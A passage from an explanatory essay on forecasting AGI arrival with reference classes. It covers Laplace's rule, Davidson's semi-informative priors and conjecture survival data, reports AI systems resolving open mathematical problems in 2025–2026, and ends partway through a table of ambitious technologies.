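# Data quality and relevance in reference classes for forecasting when AGI will arrive

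## What makes a reference class informative

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost. One way to estimate when AGI will arrive is to set aside the details of current AI research and look at how long comparable undertakings took. Forecasters call these cases a reference class. Transport planners use the method for roads and railways, where they can look up the costs of many earlier projects. No earlier projects resemble AGI that closely, so forecasters have to borrow cases from other parts of science and technology, and their estimates depend a good deal on which cases they choose.

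Mathematical conjectures provide better data than ambitious technologies but are less relevant to AGI. The year a conjecture was published is usually known, and so is the year of any proof, so a forecaster can count how many conjectures stayed open for how long. But a proof is a single argument that one person can sometimes find with pencil and paper, which makes it a poor stand-in for AGI. Technologies that an entire research field set out to build look more like AGI, but nobody kept a register of them. Historians can disagree about when the effort to build one began, and people have largely forgotten the fields that failed.

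In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), a report for the funder then called Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson drew numbers from four reference classes. He thought his data on conjectures was his best, but he rated conjectures the least informative of the four. He rated ambitious technologies the most informative, even though his list of them suffers from selection bias, meaning that the cases on record differ systematically from all the cases that occurred.

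### Data quality and relevance

A base rate is how often, or how fast, the outcome of interest occurred within a reference class. Forecasting from a base rate is called taking the outside view. Taking the inside view means starting from the details of the case, such as the plan, the people, and the obstacles they can foresee.

Bent Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, retells a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman about a team he belonged to that was writing a curriculum for a new subject in Israeli high schools. Each member wrote down how many months the work would take, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30. Then someone asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. He recalled that about 40 percent of them had given up, and he could not think of any among the rest that had finished in under seven years or taken more than ten. The team carried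 on anyway and finished eight years later.

The expert's data were very poor by ordinary standards, since he had only his memory and no list of cases or dates. But he was comparing the team with very similar ones, which did the same kind of work with roughly the same skills, and this comparison was years more accurate than the team's own estimates. A forecast can therefore be useful despite poor data if the reference class is a good match. This is the main reason not to choose a class simply because it has the best records.

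Data quality is how well a forecaster knows the base rate of a class. It depends partly on the number of cases. The *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), which concerns a Canadian hydroelectric scheme, gives 20 to 30 past projects as the typical minimum to get started. How the cases were selected matters at least as much. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) warns that the projects people recall easily are typically the successful ones, and calls finding projects with valid data the hardest and slowest part of the process. To estimate durations, a forecaster also needs accurate start and end dates, and the start of a research effort is often less clear than its end.

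A reference class should also include cases that have not ended, which statisticians call censored. If a conjecture has been open for 80 years, for example, we know only that it takes at least 80 years to settle. Leaving such cases out can make the estimated rate of success much too high, even if every recorded date is correct. Suppose ten research fields each began work on some goal fifty years ago. Four succeeded, after 10, 20, 30 and 40 years, and six are still trying. The successful fields alone give four completions in 100 years of work, or one per 25 years of work. The other six fields add 300 years of work and no completions, which lowers the rate to one per 100 years of work.

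Relevance is how close a class's base rate is likely to be to the rate that applies to AGI. It has several parts, and a class can do well on one and badly on another. The goals in the class should be about as ambitious as AGI, and the people pursuing them should have put in effort on a similar scale, since two people working for fifty years put in much less effort than a whole field does in that time. The pace of technological progress at the time also matters. Davidson argues that a year in ancient times should count for much less than a modern year, because technology advanced much more slowly then. The members should also resemble one another. If some took five years and others five hundred, their average is a weak guide to any one of them or to AGI.

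*Quality Control and Due Diligence in Project Management* (2013) argues that physical uniqueness, which people who dislike the outside view often raise as an objection, does not matter because statistical prediction requires only statistical similarity. Rail schemes differ in many ways, yet they are highly likely to overrun their budgets and attract fewer passengers than forecast. The argument seems right for railways, where the overruns are on record. It also shows that an unusual project can have a reference class, but nobody can demonstrate that AGI is statistically similar to any class until someone has built it.

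### An old trade-off

The tension between having enough cases and having the right ones is much older than AI. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) illustrates it with life insurance. To estimate the chance that a woman called Alice will die within a year, an insurer would like to look at people identical to her in every way, but there are none. The insurer has to include people who differ from her, and it can choose them in many ways, each with its own mortality rate.

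The English logician John Venn, whose 1866 work Roth and Tolbert cite on the problem, said that a sensible person starts with cases that share every known attribute of the one in hand and, when there are too few, drops an attribute. Each dropped attribute adds cases but makes them less suitable, so the person stops when the gain in quantity no longer makes up for the loss in quality. The twentieth-century philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach reduced this to the rule that one should use the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist.

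Both pieces of advice work best when the candidate classes are nested, so that one is clearly narrower than another. Venn saw that they often aren't. He imagined that nine in ten Englishmen are harmed by living in Madeira, while nine in ten people with consumption benefit from it. John Smith, an Englishman with consumption, must decide whether to go. Neither class contains the other, so the rule about narrowness doesn't help, and only figures for Englishmen with consumption would settle the matter. Venn granted that in practice people would go by the state of Smith's lungs, which surely has more to do with his health than his birthplace does. But he pointed out that this relies on knowledge about causes that the two sets of statistics don't contain.

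Like John Smith, AGI can be placed in several reference classes. It is something a research field is trying to build, many people expect that it would transform work if it arrived, and it may contain a number of hard intellectual problems. Each description puts it in a different class. None of these classes contains the others, and hardly anything fits all three descriptions. A forecaster who prefers one class to another is relying on a theory about what makes things take a long time.

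In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Alan Hájek (2007) argued that versions of the classical, logical, propensity and subjectivist accounts of probability each face their own form of the reference class problem. Philosophers used to treat it as a difficulty for frequentists, who identify probabilities with frequencies in a class. In Hájek's view, the versions of other accounts that seem to avoid the problem do so by being too uninformative to guide anyone's beliefs. He thought we could resolve part of the problem by accepting that every probability is relative to some condition, so that John Smith has one chance given that he is English and another given that he is consumptive. He conceded that this leaves open the practical question of which condition to act on.

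Roth and Tolbert offer a solution to this problem for cases with many predictions and many outcomes. When a hospital predicts readmission for thousands of patients, two statistical models may disagree about many of them. Those patients then form a reference class of their own, and their actual outcomes will show that at least one model is wrong, so that someone can correct it. Repeating this reduces the disagreement. Roth and Tolbert are explicit that the procedure does not solve the problem for a single individual. The arrival of AGI is a single event, so the procedure cannot test whether conjectures or ambitious technologies made the better comparison.

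Flyvbjerg asks practitioners to make the same compromise as Venn, choosing a class wide enough to yield meaningful statistics yet "narrow enough to be truly comparable" to their project. Transport planners can meet both demands. Flyvbjerg reports average cost overruns of 44.7 percent for rail, 33.8 percent for bridges and tunnels and 20.4 percent for roads. These differences justify separate classes, and each class still has enough projects to show a spread of outcomes. British guidance described in *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* uses that spread to adjust estimates. For a road, a funder adds 15 percent to the estimate if willing to accept a 50 percent risk of overrun, or 32 percent if willing to accept only a 20 percent risk. For rail, a funder who accepts a 50 percent risk adds 40 percent.

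Flyvbjerg also notes that choosing the right reference class is harder for new and unfamiliar technologies, and that the outside view may miss outcomes beyond all precedent. Both problems apply to AGI, but they matter little for most building projects, which he says use well-known technology and are new only to the people doing them.

### Sampling error and mismatch

A little arithmetic makes the trade-off exact. Suppose the true rate that applies to the target is t, and the true rate in the reference class is c. A forecaster draws k cases at random from the class and uses their average as the estimate for the target. The error then has two parts: the distance of the sample average from c, and the distance of c from t. Squaring the error and taking the expectation gives

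expected squared error = σ²/k + (c − t)²

where σ² is the variance of outcomes within the class. There is no cross term, because the average of a random sample is as likely to err in one direction as the other, in the sense that its errors average to zero. The first term is the sampling variance and the second is the squared mismatch between class and target. More cases shrink the first term and do nothing whatever to the second.

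In an invented example, the target's true chance of success is 30 percent. One reference class has 400 cases and a true success rate of 50 percent, and another has 10 cases and a true rate of 35 percent. The typical error (the square root of the expected squared error) is about 20 percentage points for the large class and about 16 for the small one, so the small class gives the better estimate. Raising the large class to 4,000 cases leaves its typical error at about 20 points, because nearly all of that error comes from the mismatch with the target. Raising the small class to 40 cases reduces its typical error to about 9 points.

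Data quality can sometimes matter more than relevance. The formula assumes a random sample. If the records favour successes, the sample average settles around a rate c′ that differs from the true rate for the class, and the second term becomes (c′ − t)². Selection bias therefore causes the same kind of error as irrelevance, and adding more data of the same sort does not reduce it. A class that closely resembles AGI but lists only famous successes may give a less accurate estimate than a less similar class with a complete list. The errors from selection bias and irrelevance can also happen to cancel, but a forecaster would have no way of noticing.

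A road planner can estimate the mismatch by checking how well the class predicted other roads. Nobody can calculate the mismatch for AGI, because that would require knowing t, which is what the forecast is meant to find. Forecasters can measure the sampling variance but can only argue about the mismatch, so it is tempting to report only the variance.

### Laplace's rule

To turn a base rate into a date, a forecaster needs some model of how success arrives. Davidson asks the reader to imagine someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference, which people usually consider the start of AI research. Once a year, this person learns how much work and computing power went into AI and whether AGI exists yet. Davidson then asks how likely this person should have thought it, by 2020, that AGI would arrive by 2036.

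The simplest answer comes from Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. To apply his method to AGI, forecasters can treat each year of AI research as a trial with a fixed but unknown probability p of success. They start by considering every value of p from 0 to 1 equally likely, which averages to a 50 percent chance of success in the first year. Each failure then shifts belief towards smaller values of p. After n failures and no successes, the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(n + 2).

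By 2020, 64 years had passed without AGI, so Laplace's rule gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in the next year and a 65/66 chance of another year without it. The chance of sixteen more years without AGI is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, which simplifies to 65/81, or about 80 percent. Under Laplace's rule, the chance of AGI by 2036 is therefore about 20 percent.

Davidson objects that the rule was absurdly optimistic at the start. Applied in 1956, it would have given AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving within a year and a 91 percent chance within ten years. Ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed in their first year, which is clear without any knowledge of AI. The later failures reduce this early optimism but don't remove it, so the 20 percent is too high as well. The rule's answers also depend on the length of a trial, which is arbitrary. The chance of success in the first decade is 83 percent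 with two-year trials and 99 percent with one-month trials.

### Davidson's four inputs

Davidson keeps Laplace's rule but turns its built-in assumptions into four inputs that can be varied. The first-trial probability is the probability, judged before any failures, that the first trial succeeds. Laplace had fixed it at one half. The number of virtual successes determines how strongly failures lower the estimate. The other two inputs are the date from which to start counting failures and the definition of a trial. Davidson's basic choices for these are 1956 and one calendar year of sustained research.

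The term "virtual successes" comes from a way of picturing the starting belief as if it were data. Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/N. One can imagine having already watched vN trials, of which v succeeded, since v/(vN) is 1/N. Now n real trials fail. The total rises to vN + n, the number of successes stays at v, and the estimate for the next trial becomes

v/(vN + n) = 1/(N + n/v).

More virtual successes make the imaginary record longer, so the same number of real failures lowers the estimate less. If the first-trial probability is 1/100 and a hundred years pass without success, the estimate falls to 1/200 with one virtual success, 1/110 with ten, and 1/1100 with a tenth of one. Davidson finds the drop too small with ten virtual successes and too large with a tenth of one, and he prefers values between 0.5 and 1.

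The number of virtual successes a forecaster uses should depend partly on how closely the reference classes match AGI. If AGI clearly belonged to one class whose members were all about equally hard, a forecaster could be confident about how hard AGI is and should use many virtual successes. If AGI is only loosely linked to several classes that imply different levels of difficulty, the forecaster should use fewer, partly because none of the classes is a close match.

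With one virtual success the sums are easy. The chance of failure next year is (N + n − 1)/(N + n), and multiplying over m further years makes the middle terms cancel, just as they did for Laplace. The chance of AGI within m years, given n failures so far, is

m/(N − 1 + n + m).

Davidson's central value for the first-trial probability is 1/300. With 64 failed years to 2020 and 16 years ahead, this gives 16/(299 + 64 + 16) = 16/379, or 4.2 percent. The same formula gives another way to judge the input: set n to zero and m to 299, and the answer is one half. A first-trial probability of 1/300 amounts to saying, in 1956, that AGI had an even chance of taking about three centuries. (The two figures are easy to confuse. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), an otherwise helpful explanation of the model, gives 4 percent as Davidson's first-trial probability.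 That is the chance by 2036; the first-trial probability is a third of one percent.)

Changing the first-trial probability to 1/100 raises the chance by 2036 to 8.9 percent. Changing it to 1/1000 lowers it to 1.5 percent. Davidson's results for the other inputs, with the first-trial probability at or around his central value, look like this:

| Input varied | Values | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
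| First-trial probability | 1/1000, 1/300, 1/100 | 1.5%, 4.2%, 8.9% |
| Virtual successes | 0.5, 1, 2 | 3.6%, 4.2%, 4.7% |
| Start of counting | 1945, 1956, 2000 | 4.1%, 4.2%, 4.8% |
| What counts as a trial | calendar year, 1% more researcher-years, 1% more computing power | 4%, 8%, 15% |

The middle two rows hardly matter, because failures change the estimate little when the first-trial probability is low. Sixty-four years without AGI lower Laplace's estimate for the next year from 1/2 to 1/66, but they lower an estimate of 1/300 only to 1/364. Anyone who thought at the outset that AGI would probably take centuries has little reason to be surprised that it did not arrive in six decades.

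The last row matters more because research effort and computing power have been growing quickly. If progress comes from proportional growth in either one, each calendar year contains many trials. Part of the jump to 15 percent comes from a later starting date, to which Davidson gave half the weight for computing power. That date is when enough computing power to run a human brain first became affordable. Still, the first-trial probability makes the largest difference in the table, about sixfold across his preferred range. It also affects the last row, since one of his ways to set the probabilities for the other kinds of trial is to convert the calendar-year figure. Epoch AI also highlights the choice of reference classes as having a very large effect on the final conclusions. After Davidson mixed the different kinds of trial and allowed some chance that AGI is impossible, his overall central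 estimate was about 8 percent by 2036, with a range from 1 to 18 percent.

These figures date from 2020, and the passage of time alone changes them. At the end of 2025, with 69 failures and 11 years left, the 4.2 percent becomes 11/379, or 2.9 percent. Nearly all of the fall comes from the shorter window. None of it reflects AI progress since 2020, because the model excludes by design all evidence about how close AGI is. Davidson meant the result as a starting point for forecasters to revise using such evidence. He also warned that it would be too high for the next few years at a time when the best systems fell far short of AGI.

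### From reference classes to a first-trial probability

Because the forecast depends heavily on the first-trial probability, Davidson sets out a procedure for choosing it. The forecaster lists several classes that might bear on how hard AGI is, and uses whatever data and intuition are available to derive a constraint from each. A constraint can be an upper bound, a lower bound or a point estimate of the first-trial probability. The forecaster then weights the constraints by the relevance of their classes and combines them, with a formula or informally.

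Running the model in reverse converts a track record into a constraint. If the members of a class succeed within m years with probability q, and there is one virtual success, then N = 1 + m(1 − q)/q. Davidson illustrates this with made-up figures. Suppose a quarter of hard problems in computer science are solved within 20 years. Then N is 61, so this class suggests a first-trial probability of about 1/60. Now suppose research fields reach their ambitious goals within 50 years more than 5 percent of the time. The first-trial probability is then above roughly 1/950, which he rounds to 1/1000. And if fewer than one technology per century has automated as much work as AGI would, the chance of AGI in particular should be below 1/100 a year.

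The imaginary forecaster in his example ends up between 1/1000 and 1/100, setting aside the computer-science figure because AGI looks more like a large collection of such problems than like any one of them. This judgment about relevance excludes the only one of the three classes with a definite number.

Forecasters can put bounds on a success rate with poorer data than they need for a point estimate. To estimate that research fields succeed at a rate of one in 300 a year, they need a decent list of attempts, including failures. A few well-documented successes and a rough idea of how many fields have tried may be enough to show that the rate is not as low as one in 3,000. The drawback is that bounds leave a wide range, which for AGI includes forecasts that differ severalfold.

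The procedure works best when some class has both good data and high relevance. Davidson expected that AGI might have no such class. In that case, he would use the classes and data that exist and treat the constraints as "no more than suggestive". Other considerations can override any of them. He hoped that several weak arguments, each from a different class, would together narrow the range.

He wrote that for each of his four reference classes, the relevance was unclear, he had not found high-quality data, or both. He used no formula to combine them, and he thought a reasonable person could differ from his exact numbers by at least a factor of three in either direction. Changing his central value of 1/300 by a factor of three gives a range of 1/900 to 1/100. The chance of AGI by 2036 then ranges from 1.6 to 8.9 percent, which covers nearly all of his preferred range.

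## Mathematical conjectures: the best data and the least relevance

A mathematical conjecture is a precise statement that someone has proposed as true but nobody has yet proved. Davidson took his estimate for this class from AI Impacts, a research group that studies when advanced AI might arrive. On that estimate, an open conjecture has about a 1/170 chance of being settled in any given year.

In 2014 AI Impacts searched Wikipedia for conjectures and recorded when someone proposed each one and when, if ever, someone resolved it. In 2020 the group updated the list with any changes in status. Bergal (2020), in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, reported that the share of conjectures still open closely fits exponential decay with a half-life of 117 years.

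### Counting the conjectures that are still open

The open conjectures on the list are censored cases, and AI Impacts included them by using the Kaplan-Meier method, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. The statistician goes through the cases from shortest to longest duration. At each resolution, they multiply a running product by the fraction of conjectures lasting at least that long that remained open afterwards. An open conjecture counts as a survivor up to its present age and then drops out of the calculation.

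Six real conjectures illustrate the arithmetic. *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (Kang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives dates for the four solved ones below. The other two, the unit distance conjecture and the Jacobian conjecture, were still open in 2020. The unit distance conjecture proposes a limit on how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and the Jacobian conjecture proposes a condition under which a polynomial map can be reversed.

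| Conjecture | Posed | Years until resolved, or until 2020 | Conjectures that lasted this long | Estimated share still open afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 1963 | 8 | 6 | 5/6 = 83% |
| Weil | 1949 | 24 | 5 | 83% × 4/5 = 67% |
| Burnside | 1902 | 60 | 4 | 67% × 3/4 = 50% |
| Unit distance | 1946 | 74, still open | 3 | 50% |
| Heawood | 1890 | 78 | 2 | 50% × 1/2 = 25% |
| Jacobian | 1939 | 81, still open | 1 | 25% |

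The two open conjectures make the earlier drops in the curve smaller because they count among the survivors, though they never cause a drop themselves. Without them, the curve would reach 50 percent at 24 years instead of 60.

The method assumes that the conjectures that drop out would have been resolved at the same pace as those that stay. This is doubtful for mathematics. Only old conjectures provide data on long durations, and for much of the time they were open there were far fewer mathematicians, so a conjecture from 1990 may well be resolved faster than one from 1790.

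### From a half-life to 1/170

If the share still open halves every 117 years, then after t years it is

S(t) = 2^(−t/117) = e^(−λt), with λ = ln 2 / 117 ≈ 0.0059.

The chance that an open conjecture stays open for one more year is S(t + 1)/S(t). On an exponential curve, this equals e^(−λ) for every t, so the yearly chance of resolution is constant. On this curve, a conjecture that has been open for two centuries is as likely to be resolved next year as one posed last week. The yearly chance of resolution is about 0.59 percent, or 1/169, which Davidson rounds to 1/170.

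A constant yearly chance is a little surprising. If some conjectures are much easier than others, the easy ones should be resolved first, and the yearly chance should fall as mostly hard ones remain. Perhaps the conjectures on the list are about equally hard. Or perhaps the chance would have fallen, but the growing number of mathematicians made up for it. The curve alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

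Converting the half-life to a first-trial probability also involves a choice. In Davidson's model, each failure lowers the chance of success in the next year, whereas the exponential curve keeps that chance constant. With one virtual success, a first-trial probability of 1/170 takes 169 years to give an even chance of success. To reproduce the 117-year half-life, a forecaster would have to start from 1/118. The chance of AGI by 2036, given none by 2020, is 6.4 percent starting from 1/170 and 8.1 percent starting from 1/118.

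Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, had already studied a similar list of conjectures from Wikipedia, of which 60 were solved and 84 open. They found that a rate of 0.01 a year fitted reasonably well. That rate implies an average wait of 100 years, or a half-life of 69 years. The average wait is easy to confuse with the half-life of "about 100 years" in Bergal's summary. The two studies' estimates differ by a factor of 1.7, although both drew on Wikipedia. Hisano and Sornette also found their data too sparse to tell an exponential curve from several other shapes.

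Hisano and Sornette also used their rate to make a forecast, which shows how easily a constant yearly chance can mislead. The forecast was for the P versus NP problem, which is roughly the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. An article in *New Scientist* had used 18 solved problems to put the chance of a solution by 2024 at about 50 percent. Hisano and Sornette put it at 41 percent. A rate of 0.01 a year gives 41 percent for the 53 years from 1971, when Stephen Cook posed the problem, to 2024. But by 2012 the problem had already gone unsolved for 41 of those years, and at a constant rate the chance of a solution in the remaining 12 was only 11 percent. Hisano and Sornette say they also allowed for the growing number of mathematicians, but the rate would have had to more than quadruple to raise the chance from 11 percent to 41.

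The same mistake is possible with AGI. At the AI Impacts rate, the chance of AGI arriving between 1956 and 2036 is 38 percent, but given that it had not arrived by 2020, the chance of it arriving by 2036 is 9 percent.

### Which way the biases push

The list contains the conjectures that people remember, and Bergal suspects that people are more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it. If old, unsolved conjectures are missing, the estimated rate is too high. She also notes that a conjecture may become famous because it was hard. In that case the list leaves out easy conjectures that mathematicians settled quickly, and the estimated rate is too low for conjectures in general.

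Hisano and Sornette concluded that the records probably omit many conjectures that took between a few years and a few decades to resolve. In their data, the number of new conjectures grew by about 2 percent a year, tripling every 55 years. At that rate, young conjectures should greatly outnumber old ones among those still open, but their list had too few young ones. The data fitted the expected pattern much better once they removed every duration shorter than 20 years.

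Whether this matters for AGI depends on what the forecaster wants to compare AGI with. Someone who thinks AGI is at least as hard as a famous conjecture might prefer a list without easy conjectures. AI Impacts did not deliberately select for difficulty, but choosing famous conjectures may have had much the same effect.

It is less obvious whether the other flaws raise or lower the estimate. Bergal thinks recently solved conjectures are probably over-represented, which she says matters only because the rate at which people pose conjectures has changed. She also warns that the last hundred years of the curve are based on few cases, which makes that part unreliable but doesn't bias the estimate in a predictable direction.

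The fit omits the curve's final point, at 750 years, because its value was zero and the spreadsheet function that AI Impacts used takes logarithms, which are undefined at zero. A Kaplan-Meier curve reaches zero whenever the longest-lasting case is a resolved one, so a single old conjecture can produce such a point. The fitted curve predicts that 1.2 percent of conjectures would still be open after 750 years, so the omission probably makes little difference. Replacing the zero with a value very close to it would, if anything, have made the curve steeper and the estimated rate higher.

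Nobody has measured these biases, so we cannot say whether 1/170 is too high or too low overall. But they would have to be very large to matter as much as whether we can learn anything about AGI from conjectures.

### How much AGI resembles a conjecture

The best case for using the class is conditional. Bergal writes that if open theoretical problems in AI are similar to mathematical problems, then the time people take to solve mathematical problems may help with a first guess about the AI problems. This is reasonable, because if AGI depends on a difficult idea, how long other difficult ideas took has some bearing on how long this one will take.

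A mathematical conjecture specifies exactly what a proof must show, so whether a finished proof succeeds has a definite answer. AGI is a broad engineering goal, and people who agree about what an AI system can do may still disagree about whether it amounts to AGI. The effort also differs, since a conjecture can go for years with hardly anyone working on it, while the researchers and computing power devoted to AI have grown quickly.

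Conjectures also leave the list when someone disproves them. The equivalent for AGI would be a proof that it is impossible, which would not count as success. Disproofs are common, at least in recent work. Jin, Ke and Sui (2026), in *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, surveyed mathematics papers whose authors disclosed substantial use of AI. They found 510 records of open problems that those authors described as fully resolved, 181 of them by disproof.

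The worry from Davidson's example, that AGI looks more like a large collection of hard problems than like any single one, also applies to conjectures, and it can change the forecast enormously. Suppose AGI required solutions to ten independent problems, each with a half-life of 117 years. The chance of solving all ten within 80 years would be less than one in 10,000, and it would take about 456 years to reach an even chance. If instead there were ten independent routes to AGI, each with that same half-life, and any one of them were enough, the half-life for AGI would be under 12 years. The conjecture data don't show which of these cases is closer to the truth.

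Modelling AGI as several goals that all had to be met lowered Davidson's estimated chance of success mainly in the early decades. The chance by 2036 stayed similar because his model treats each goal's difficulty as uncertain and does not assume how many had been met by 2020. The ten-problem example fixes the difficulty of the problems at the historical average for conjectures, even though that difficulty is uncertain. Davidson ranked this reference class last because he doubted that resolving a conjecture was much like developing AGI.

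### What AI systems have done to open problems

Since 2025, AI systems have begun to resolve open problems on their own. The best records concern the problems of Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed thousands of questions, many of them minor. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at Manchester, keeps a public list of more than a thousand. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of the open ones. Bloom's site listed a problem as open if he did not know of a solution. As The Decoder reported in *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed.

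This makes the changing totals hard to interpret. Sawhney and Sellke, in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), counted 685 open problems out of 1,105 at the end of October 2025. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reported 652 open and 565 solved by August 2026. The number of solved problems therefore rose by about 145 in ten months, compared with 111 changes from open to solved in the 20 months to August 2025. The later increase may include problems solved by humans, problems whose existing proofs were rediscovered, and problems that were already solved when Bloom added them.

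Google DeepMind ran a system on 700 problems from the list and reported results on 13. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that 13 out of 700 is not a success rate, because the 13 include both new solutions and old ones found in the literature. By Quanta Magazine's count, four of the 13 were new.

The clearest test is *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), for which researchers chose 68 open problems in advance for their interest and difficulty, allowed $300 per problem and required a formal proof of each solution. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and four other models solved none. Further attempts, some more expensive, brought the total to five. At that stage AI could solve some open problems cheaply, but it had not solved most of the problems on the list.

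Several much more famous problems have also been solved, or may have been. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes results at very different stages of checking. The table gives their status in late November 2026 and includes later news about the Riemann hypothesis.

| Problem | Posed | Result announced in 2026 | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture | 1946 | Disproof (May) | Nine mathematicians verified the argument |
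| Jacobian conjecture | 1939 | Counterexample in three dimensions, and so in all higher ones (July) | Proof software confirmed it within a day |
| Whether the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure | 1947 | Construction (August) | A formal proof exists, and experts find the result plausible but are still examining it |
| Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | Proof (November) | Several independent proof checkers accepted it |
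| Whether solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids can break down with no outside force | 2000, as a prize problem | Proof that they can (November) | No independent check, and the numerical part is unpublished |

The Jacobian counterexample, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found with the company's Claude model, was especially easy to check. The conjecture was that a map can always be reversed if its Jacobian determinant is the same nonzero number at every point. Roytburg (2026) explains in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* that the new map has a determinant of −2 everywhere but sends three different starting points to the same place. Anyone can confirm this by calculation. The two-dimensional case, which Liu says experts care about most, remains open.

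Alpöge and Claude produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the zeta function closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step, and is far too long for anyone to read. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* reports that the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified both the proof and the statement the next day.

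Checking the statement matters because a program can verify a valid proof of the wrong theorem. In September 2026, OpenAI published a Lean proof for a version of the Navier–Stokes problem with an outside force, and Liu notes a dispute over whether its formal statement matches the informal one. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), the checkers of the Riemann hypothesis proof found that Alpöge had proved exactly the statement already in the library. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million-dollar prize, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. The listing does not suggest an error, because the institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance.

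The results OpenAI released on 6 October 2026 are much less settled. An unreleased model had worked on about 4,000 problems, and the company published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. About half had not been fully verified. Within days OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error and revised fourteen. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty and found only one with a formal proof.

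Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42 percent of the main results had a Lean proof by late November. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the manuscripts to be right or fixable but thought some would contain errors, possibly serious ones. Anyone updating the AI Impacts list should therefore list a conjecture as open until someone has checked its proof. The same applies to the 510 resolutions that Jin and colleagues counted, because they rest on the authors' own descriptions.

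### A rate that AI is changing

The number of famous conjectures resolved in 2026 is weaker evidence of a change than it may seem. If each open conjecture had a 1/170 chance of being resolved per year, a list of 84, like the 2012 list, would see about one resolution every two years. The Jacobian conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis were resolved within about four months of each other, but even at that rate, the chance of two or more resolutions in a given year would be roughly 9 percent. People also wait until results are in before choosing which ones to talk about.

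The way these problems were resolved is better evidence. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* reports that Alpöge worked with Claude for about six weeks on a problem that had been open for 167 years, and that he does not yet understand all of the argument. The same kind of system can work on many conjectures at once. None of this was possible during the centuries behind the 117-year half-life, so there is little reason to expect the old rate to continue.

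The historical rate can still inform a starting belief about how long hard intellectual problems took people working without AI. Davidson used it this way to help choose a first-trial probability for 1956. Using it to predict how many conjectures will be resolved in the 2030s would be a mistake, because AI now affects the rate.

A survival curve would show the change slowly because it pools recent years with all the earlier ones. Adding three new solutions to the 60 in Hisano and Sornette's list would raise the average rate by only about 5 percent, even if the current rate had risen tenfold.

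## Ambitious technologies that research fields set out to build

Unlike most conjectures, AGI has had a research field working towards it since 1956. Davidson therefore thought AGI had more in common with other ambitious technologies that a serious field of science or engineering had set out to build. In a shorter post on the same work, *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, he gave this reference class more weight than any other.

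He had no data on how often such fields succeed, only a list of achievements with rough dates. From that list he drew three values for the first-trial probability: a lower bound of 1/3000, a conservative estimate of 1/300 and an optimistic one of 1/50. The conservative estimate equals his central value for AGI overall, and he thought anything below 1/3000 or above 1/50 would be hard to justify. The list seems to have shaped his forecast more than the much better data on conjectures did.

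### Why AGI fits the class

In a supplement to his report *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, Davidson calls a technology feasible if a large proportion of experts think it will eventually be possible and a reasonable proportion think it may be possible within a few decades. He concludes from surveys of AI researchers that AGI meets both conditions, although some researchers regard it as a pipe dream. The human brain also shows that a physical system can be generally intelligent, though he grants that perhaps only a biological one can.

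The aim of building AGI goes back to the start of the field. The proposal for the Dartmouth conference assumed that a machine could in principle simulate every feature of intelligence. By the late 2010s the effort was also well funded. Davidson puts the number of organisations researching AGI at forty, citing a 2017 survey by Seth Baum. He also cites a Forbes report that one of them, DeepMind, spent $483 million in 2018 on about 700 employees.

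Davidson thinks the first-trial probability for AGI shouldn't be tiny, mainly because a serious field is trying to build it. He would give a much lower probability to discovering the philosopher's stone, which no such field is looking for.

Using this evidence is somewhat odd, because Davidson's imaginary forecaster, being isolated, would not have known what researchers in 2017 thought of AI's prospects. This probably makes little difference, since the founders of the field also thought their goal was feasible.

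### Ten achievements and their dates

Davidson writes that he would ideally have gathered data on how often fields with ambitious goals succeed. Instead, he offers his list as an "intuition pump" and does not claim that it is complete.

| Achievement | Starting point | End point | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear energy | 1930: strong nuclear force unknown | 1945: atom bomb | 15 |
| Genetics | 1927: parts of DNA not yet identified | 1957: relationship between DNA, RNA and proteins understood | 30 |
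| Antibiotics | 1900: treatments mostly folklore | 1962: most of today's classes on the market | 62 |
| Flight | 1900: no controlled, sustained flight in heavier-than-air craft | 1969: moon landing and jumbo jet | 69 |
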